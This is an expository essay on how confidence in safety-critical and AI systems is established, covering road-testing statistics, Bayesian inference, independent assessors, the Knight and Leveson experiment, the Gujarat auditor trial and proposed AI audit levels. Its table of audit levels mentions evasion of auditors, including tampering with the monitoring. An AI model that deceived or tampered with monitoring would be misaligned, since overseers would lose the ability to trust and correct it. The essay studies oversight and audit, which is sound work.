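The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test, and a software update may change it. If engineers fix the fault behind a failure, the new version is probably better, but the fix may have added a worse fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), the new version must run for a long time without a failure before engineers can be highly confident that the fix did not add such a fault.

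Relying on steady improvement does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military command and control program whose developers fixed a fault after every failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

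*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. If the count restarted from zero with each version and the maker updated the software every month, the 100-car fleet would cover about 1.8 million miles per version, less than 1% of the 275 million needed, so no version would ever qualify.

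Counting every mile driven by earlier versions is too generous, since it assumes that no update made anything worse. How much of the record should carry over depends on the change. If the maker changes the colour scheme of the passenger's screen, almost all of the record should still count, provided engineers can show that the screen cannot affect the driving. If the maker retrains the pedestrian detector, the old miles are much weaker evidence about the new version. Someone has to judge how much of the old evidence still counts, and an assessor should examine that judgement because the maker would like to count all of it.

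In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted trends to how often human safety drivers took over from the car during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. They thought that extending such falling trends into the future could help a company plan further testing. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), explains why the trends are not suitable for safety claims. Among other problems, a company can reduce takeovers by choosing quieter streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

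### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

If tests before release cannot establish that a system's failure rate is very low, strong confidence that it is must come mostly from argument and judgement. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but its developers will test it for only a thousand. Even if the program never fails during the test, an observer will believe it meets the requirement only if they more or less believed so beforehand.

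Engineers may have good reasons for such a belief. The design may be simple, it may differ only slightly from one with a long record, or a mathematical proof may cover part of it. Each reason has limits. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Experience with earlier products is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nobody had a prior opinion of it, the chance that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure even if the new system resembles the old ones. In 2011, the same authors were disappointed by how little hard evidence there was on whether recommended engineering practices work.

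Another response is to avoid needing such strong claims. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. This is good advice for driverless cars too, where feasible. But requirements have often become stricter instead. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, and by 2011 the equivalent figure for a proposed British reactor was once in a billion.

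Littlewood and Strigini argue that whichever practices a regulator requires, somebody has to claim that they make accidents rare enough, and that claim has some probability of being false. They therefore disagree with engineers who conclude that nobody should put probabilities on design faults because the figures invite self-deception. They also disagree with those who have cited the same arithmetic to defend rules that require good practice but no failure rate. They deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. It seems better to state a shaky probability in the safety case and let an assessor challenge it than to leave it out, because people may then treat the claim as certain.

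### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The ordinary version requires an assessor to assign a probability to every failure rate a car might have, which nobody can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs. The calculation then uses whichever complete set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs leaves the least confidence after the test. Zhao and colleagues applied a new variant of the method to driverless cars.

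Here is a simple example with invented beliefs. Before any road tests, the safety case makes an assessor 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, *p*. The assessor has no view on how bad the car is otherwise. In the least favourable case, a good car has exactly a tenth of the human rate and a bad car is only just worse than human drivers, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is at least

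0.9*e*<sup>−*pn*/10</sup> / (0.9*e*<sup>−*pn*/10</sup> + 0.1*e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>)

This reaches 99% confidence after about 244 million miles. The simple formula, which uses no prior belief, would require 422 million. If the assessor had started at only 50%, the conservative method would require 468 million, more than the simple formula.

The two 99% figures mean slightly different things. The one from the simple formula means only that a car as bad as the limit allows would rarely do so well, whereas the Bayesian one is the probability that this car is good enough. A regulator wants to know the Bayesian figure, but it depends on the starting belief.

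*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence. Suppose an assessor assumes that a bad car would kill somebody every 10,000 miles. Driving 100,000 miles without a death almost rules out such a car, so the assessor's confidence that the car is safe jumps from 90% to more than 99.99%. But the dangerous possibility was a car slightly worse than a human driver, and 100,000 miles without a death are almost no evidence against that.

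The method is clearly better than just counting miles, because it makes people write down what they believed before the test. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, strong enough prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. But a company that wants to drive fewer miles can raise its figure for prior confidence, so that figure probably needs independent checking more than any other in the calculation.

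### What an assessor's approval adds

Suppose 90% of safety cases are sound, and an assessor passes 95% of the sound ones and fails the other 5% because of misunderstandings or missing paperwork. How much confidence a pass should give then depends on what share of the flawed cases the assessor catches.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 safety cases are sound and 100 are flawed. An assessor who passes 95% of the sound cases and catches 60% of the flawed ones will pass 855 sound cases and 40 flawed ones. Of these 895 cases, 855 are sound, so a pass raises confidence that a case is sound from 90% to about 95.5%.

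Suppose the assessor studied the same textbooks as the developers, uses the same checklists and trusts the same simulator. Even an honest and financially independent assessor would then share many of the developers' blind spots and might catch only 10% of the flawed cases. If so, 90 flawed cases would pass along with the 855 sound ones, and a pass would raise confidence only to about 90.5%.

The effect also depends on how good the safety cases were in the first place:

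| Share of flawed cases the assessor catches | Confidence after a pass, if 90% of cases are sound | Confidence after a pass, if 50% of cases are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 57.6% |
| 60% | 95.5% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

In the top row, a pass is no evidence that a safety case is sound, because the assessor rejects sound and flawed cases equally often. A good assessor makes the biggest difference where developers are unreliable. Even so, most people would not get into a car whose safety case had a 70.4% chance of being sound.

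The assessor would have to catch about 91% of the flawed cases to raise confidence from 90% to 99%. No plausible audit can by itself justify a claim such as one failure in a billion hours.

A rejection can be more informative than a pass. The better assessor rejects 105 cases, of which 60 are flawed, so the developer should take the findings seriously. The assessor who shares the developers' blind spots rejects 55 cases, of which 45 are sound, and developers may reasonably come to see audits as a nuisance.

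These figures can be used in the conservative calculation if a sound safety case is defined as one whose car's true death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. A pass from the assessor who catches 60% of flawed cases reduces the distance needed for 99% confidence from 244 million miles to 156 million. A pass from the assessor who catches 10% reduces it only to 239 million. A second opinion can therefore replace a great deal of driving if the assessor is good at catching flawed cases, but both assessors would issue the same certificate.

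### Two arguments for one claim

A developer can offer a second argument instead of asking a second person to check the first. For the reactor's shutdown system, one argument might be a statistical test and the other a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Engineers call these arguments the "legs" of the safety case.

A single leg of an argument can support only limited confidence, however much evidence it contains. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real demands. If there is a 1% chance that they do not, and the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false in that case, the total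 doubt rises to about 2%. More tests of the same kind could not bring it below 1%.

Doubts also add up when an argument needs many claims to be true. If ten unrelated claims each have a 99% chance of being true, there is about a 90% chance that all of them are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examined part of a safety case on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, expected very high confidence to be hard to reach even in individual claims, especially those about future events. It suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

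How much a second argument helps depends on whether both arguments are likely to be wrong together. If each alone gives 90% confidence, the doubt in each is 10%. Multiplying the doubts leaves 1%, or 99% confidence, but only if the arguments are independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider such independence unlikely in practice.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed in detail how a test and a proof combine. The proof depends on the specification being right, and the test depends on the oracle that marks the results. Somebody who misunderstood what the plant needs may have made the same mistake in both the specification and the oracle. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof still reduced the doubt to a third of what the test alone had left. That is a worthwhile gain, though much smaller than multiplying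 the two doubts together would often suggest.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can sometimes lower confidence even when all its evidence is favourable. For example, a vague specification is easier to satisfy than a demanding one, so a successful proof may be a sign that the specification left something out. If the testers marked their results against the same specification, those results become weaker evidence too. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

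An assessor can use these results without doing the mathematics. Before counting a second argument as added support, the assessor should check which assumptions it shares with the first. For example, if the same engineers chose the scenarios for a driving simulation and a track test, both tests will omit any scenario the engineers forgot.

In some safety cases, the two legs use the same evidence and differ only in the people who analyse it. Much independent checking works this way. Littlewood and Wright think this could give some protection against human error, particularly where hard evidence is scarce and much depends on expert judgement. The amount of protection depends on how often separate people make the same mistake.

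### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known evidence on the value of a second opinion comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable through "N-version programming", in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny.

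Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They asked 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests.

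Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and many were mistakes in reasoning. To determine whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Neither mistake came from the specification. In the early analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so the students had not simply copied their neighbours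 or learned the error from one teacher.

Separate programs still helped. According to figures the authors published later, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three taking a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly one. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also found clear evidence that using different versions brings some increase in reliability.

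Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs. They studied one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, with too little discipline and testing. They said proper methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version study, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

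Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that this study counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look quite different. They also argued that the Los Angeles specification, at 64 pages, dictated so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ. Knight and Leveson had kept their own specification short to leave the programmers free to make design choices.

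Knight and Leveson's reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but they have the stronger case. A NASA-led project ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its analysis also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that carried out the analysis. The critics' best remaining point is that professional teams with better methods might share fewer faults. That is possible, but the critics had no experiment to show it. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

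Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions of a program, which makes extra versions easy to produce. Anyone who relies on comparing those versions to catch errors should first test whether they fail on the same inputs, particularly if one model wrote them all.

### Assessors with the same training

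The experiment shows that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent, since the programmers in Virginia and California were 3,000 miles apart and still forgot the same angle. Rules on independence usually concern employers, managers and money, so they may not prevent shared errors either. The experiment compared programs written to do the same job, so it does not measure how often assessors and developers make the same mistakes.

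One reason is that some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose two assessors each catch 60% of flawed safety cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of the flawed cases (0.4 × 0.4). But suppose half of the flawed cases are easy, so that each assessor catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 25%. Each assessor still catches 60% overall, but both now miss about 28%, nearly all of them hard cases, even if they work separately.

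Training can make this worse. If every assessor learns hazard analysis from the same course, a hazard that the course leaves out will be hard for all of them to spot. Testing may not help much. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They thought it reasonable that people who write tests would make the same mistakes as people who write programs. An assessor who only reviews the developer's list of test scenarios has an even harder task, because the list directs attention to what the developer thought of.

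Even a large, competitive profession can be collectively wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that for more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though physicists around the world were checking each other's work.

Assessors are less likely to repeat the developer's errors if they write their own list of hazards before reading the developer's, use different data and a different simulator, and include people from other fields. A nurse might see that staff will ignore a sepsis alarm during a shift change, which two software engineers could miss. But assessors who are very different from the developer may understand the system less well and miss ordinary errors, so the difference is useful only if they are also competent.

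The assessor's real catch rate cannot be derived from theory. The figures of 60% and 10% are invented, and the value of a pass depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. Audit records do not show the real rate either, because they list only the flaws that assessors found. A missed flaw may be discovered only after an accident, or may never be discovered.

Nobody can safely infer independence from a clean record either. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that would fail together once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but actually fail together once in ten million. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Similarly, if disasters are rare anyway, 50 approvals with no known disasters are weak evidence that an auditing firm catches dangerous flaws. To measure the catch rate directly, researchers would have to plant known flaws in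 safety cases, give the cases to working assessors without saying where the flaws are, and count how many they find.

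## Experiments and surveys on auditors

### When the developer picks the assessor

The value of a pass depends on how many flawed safety cases the assessor catches, and developers can affect that number by choosing their own assessor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 cases are flawed. Strict firms catch 60% of flawed cases, lenient firms catch 10%, and both pass 95% of sound ones. If a public body assigns the cases at random, half to each kind of firm, 65 flawed cases will pass. If developers choose, and those with flawed cases all go to lenient firms, 90 will pass. The probability that a passed case is sound is then 90.5%, compared with 92.9% under random assignment and 90% before any audit.

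In this example, once developers notice which audit firms give fewer clients a failing result, those firms get more work, even if nobody takes a bribe or lies.

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point to clear precedents in other industries for auditors being compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of credit rating agencies. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

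*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It describes auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient because they want to be chosen again, whereas auditors appointed by a public body want to be chosen again by someone who values good work. These are idealised types drawn from earlier research, and the paper does not measure how well any regime works. It also notes that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

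### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the problem in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

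The court had added safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 (about $200), so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

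The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random choice, 240 stayed in the usual system and 233 entered a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again. These "back-checks" were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of one was 20%.
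- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the usual system. Auditors there had no warning that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

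Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant appears compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a clean chimney properly.

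| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | about 84% | about 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 61% |

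The reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less common but did not end them. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

These averages also show the largest share of violations that auditors could have caught. Under the usual system, about 44% of readings really exceeded the limit but auditors reported only about 16% as doing so, so they caught at most a little over a third of the violations. At most two-thirds of their favourable reports were right, which is little better than the 56% of all readings that were within the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors caught at most about 86% of violations, and at most about 92% of their favourable reports were right.

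Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Within these firms, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

### What happened to the pollution

The Gujarat experiment is unusual because the researchers could also measure whether better audits made the audited companies more careful. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

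The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

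The average reduction also depends partly on a few plants in the usual system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations. They had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine, such as earlier violations at the same plants, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

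The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the usual system reported more accurately after the colleges had back-checked one of their clients, which suggests that they feared being checked again.

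Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without taking the samples, or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks do little if auditors still win business by being lenient. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

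### How far the result applies to AI

Waste water is much easier to check than a driving system. An engineering college can resample the same pipe ten days later, but ten days is too short to measure a driving system's death rate again.

But a second laboratory can recheck many of the smaller claims in an AI audit. It could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of a pedestrian detector, or recount the wheelchair users in the detector's training data. If the assessor reported that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the laboratory found 4%, the assessor would have to explain the difference. A regulator could use these checks much as Gujarat did.

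Paying AI assessors for accuracy would be riskier. In Gujarat, the bonus depended on how accurately auditors reported the pollutants that the regulator wanted to control. An AI assessor's bonus would have to depend on whatever a second laboratory could check, so the assessor might spend more time on test scores and less on whether the hazard list was complete. Paying a flat fee and using back-checks to catch false or careless work would be safer.

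The Gujarat results are strong evidence about auditors' honesty and effort but almost no evidence about their competence, because Gujarat's auditors had the skills to measure pollution and lacked a reason to do it honestly. An AI assessor may be honest and hard-working but miss a hazard because of a blind spot shared with the developer. Better incentives can lead assessors to put in more effort, such as taking the time to write an independent hazard list, but they can't supply knowledge that the whole profession lacks.

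Random assignment works best when one auditor can easily replace another. In Gujarat, certified firms had more capacity than the experiment needed. Far fewer people can assess a neural network that steers a car, and a new assessor might need weeks to understand the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client. Longer assignments mean that new auditors have to learn the system less often, but they also give auditors and clients more time to become friendly.

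Finally, the plants cleaned up only where they faced serious penalties. An honest audit should make a carmaker more careful if a bad result would delay its approval, but a voluntary audit that the carmaker can keep secret gives it much less reason to change. The general lesson, that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the audit, probably applies to AI. The 80% reduction in false reports is specific to Gujarat, so it is not a reliable forecast for AI audits.

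### How well reviewers find known flaws

Researchers can study reviewers' competence by giving them work containing known errors. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, gave 59 experienced computing professionals a small program with 15 known errors. On average they found about five, and the best found nine. They often missed errors because they did not look closely enough at visibly wrong output.

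Individuals differed greatly, and the most effective methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. If each person finds a third of the errors and their misses are independent, a pair should find about 56%. The real gain may be smaller, because people working separately tend to miss the same things, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by using either of two kinds of testing. For the students, reading was no better than the best kind of testing. The number of faults found also depended on the type of program, so even for code, no single catch rate applies everywhere.

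These experiments support using careful readers as well as tests, and having two people work separately. But the programs were small, and Myers's professionals had no safety case to read. Someone reading a safety case carefully will not notice a missing hazard unless they already know to look for it. Experts may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. A score of five out of 15 is a useful warning about the limits of experienced people, but it can't be used as the catch rate for an assessor who examines a driving system for several months.

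### What practitioners report

Interviews can show how assessors work and what obstructs them, but not how many flaws they miss. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine people who had between six and 25 years of experience, two of whom certified systems for a living. The interviews covered the benefits and difficulties of safety cases, so the answers are informed opinions from a very small group.

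Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed people who had worked on real safety cases about how they decide whether the claims are true. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, but little was known about whether anybody uses them. That gap makes it harder to know what a signature on a safety case means.

People who audit AI more generally, often for unfair treatment rather than physical danger, describe practical obstacles. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 35 interviews with AI audit practitioners and concludes that effective audits remain very difficult to carry out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field and recommends that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards. It also recommends that companies disclose key parts of the findings so that other experts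 can review them.

Costanza-Chock told the American radio programme Marketplace that auditors hired by a company almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public does not learn what they found or whether the company fixed it. The researchers also found that audit methods varied widely, so two audits with the same name may involve very different amounts of work.

This account fits the incentive problem well, but a law requiring audits would bring auditors more work, so their support for one is weak evidence that audits prevent harm. Their reports of what their contracts forbid are more reliable, because they signed those contracts and others can check the terms.

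### A trial of a third-party assurance process

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a procedure for assessing AI systems. An outside assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the system's users, and collects the system's data, code and documents. The assessor then grades both how the team worked and what it produced at each stage of development, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

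The researchers tried parts of this on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had scrapped it without putting it into use. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. Neither system was safety-critical in the sense of controlling a vehicle or a medical treatment.

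The interviews revealed problems. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one of the tool's designers said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people in need of homes but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost some of their original staff, along with what those people knew, which is a good reason to start an assessment early.

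But the researchers already knew the tagging tool had failed, and they had used it to develop their procedure. They did not collect the data, performance results or documents the procedure calls for, so they mainly tested the interviews. No second team assessed the same systems, so they could not show whether two assessors would reach the same grade or how many problems both would miss.

Six outside experts who had not used the procedure then heard a ten-minute presentation on it and discussed it. Most considered it comprehensive and expected professionals to be able to use it. Three thought that differences in assessors' skill or judgement could cause errors, and one said that such errors could be quite severe. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance.

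Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. They also disclose that the accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. PwC sells assurance services, so a study by researchers with no link to such firms would be a valuable next step. The trial shows that interviews can reveal organisational problems that a test of the software alone would probably miss, but it provides no evidence that the procedure makes AI safer.

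### Which remedies the evidence supports

Paying assessors from a source the developer does not control has the most support, because it was part of the Gujarat reform. But the reform also stopped firms from choosing their auditors and added back-checks, so changing the source of payment alone might achieve much less. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of payment, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They favour serious study of insurers and regulators as payers but do not recommend a particular model, because there is so little evidence comparing them. Insurers have a reason to want accurate estimates of risk, though they could also care more about the claims they must pay than about harm to people who cannot sue.

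Disclosing fees is cheaper and could help regulators notice suspicious audits. In Gujarat, a fee of 10,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000 was a clear sign that the auditor was not doing the work. But everyone involved already knew the reports were unreliable, and the reports stayed unreliable until the experiment changed the incentives. Published fees would be more useful if a regulator had to investigate any audit priced below the cost of its tests.

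Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods, during which people cannot move in either direction between an auditing firm and a company it audits. The aim is to stop assessors from judging their recent colleagues or softening a report in the hope of a job. The Gujarat experiment did not test cooling-off periods, but a related safeguard there, a limit of three years in a row with the same auditor, did not prevent false reports in the usual system. A long cooling-off period could also exclude many of the few people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks for an audit but not lead it, which seems a sensible compromise.

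An audit standards board would write and update the rules for auditors. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards can do harm, because competing versions multiply and soon become outdated. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a connection to an image generator, so a standard written for the original version would have missed much of the later version's abilities. A permanent board could keep up with such changes. It could also make auditors examine the company's development process and safety culture as well as the finished system.

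The argument for a board relies mainly on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies in such industries have sometimes gained too much influence over regulators. The argument is also weaker for systems that change slowly. Gujarat already had certified auditors, a standard report format and the power to strike off auditors who cheated, but almost nobody checked the audits. There is therefore better evidence for a board that inspects finished audits and repeats some of the tests than for one that only writes standards. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is closer to the first kind: an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

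### Assurance levels tied to access

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels for audits of the leading AI companies, so that readers would know how much an auditor could see and how far to trust the conclusion. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
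| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Tests from outside the model, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, safety cases, incident records, interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
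| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, several audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for these companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks should make it harder for a company to present only its best results.

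Assurance levels could also be useful for safety-critical systems. They would show how deeply the auditor could examine the system, which integrity levels do not. If a driverless car had the highest integrity level but only a level 1 audit, a buyer could see the mismatch without reading the whole report.

The levels rank audits by time, access and method. The extra confidence claimed for each level is plausible, but nobody has measured how many more flaws an auditor finds at level 2 than at level 1. Researchers could test this by planting the same flaws in two copies of a safety case and giving one team level 1 access and another level 2 access.

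The order of the independence rules is also questionable. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, and level 2 adds cooling-off periods, published terms and limits on dependence on one client. The audited company can pay its auditor until level 3, which requires someone else to pay. Gujarat's auditors could enter the plants three times a year and sample the pipes and chimneys, yet many still filed false reports. Independent payment and back-checks should therefore start at the lowest level, where the auditor sees least and relies most on what the company says.

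## Accident investigations where independent checks were missing or failed

Without trials that plant flaws in real safety cases, a cruder way to test assessors is to study fatal accidents, where investigators can trace a flaw back to the people who should have caught it. Five cases have unusually full records: a radiation machine, a military patrol aircraft, an airliner and two self-driving cars. Only the cars used learned components. The radiation machine and the airliner ran conventional software, and software played no part in the patrol aircraft fire, which started when fuel reached a hot pipe.

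### Therac-25: software that no outsider had reviewed

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, a patient could receive about 100 times the intended dose.

The Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the later Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from both earlier Therac models.

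Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses. Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, after an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program did not register any correction that the operator finished within that time. The turntable therefore moved into position for electrons while the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses.

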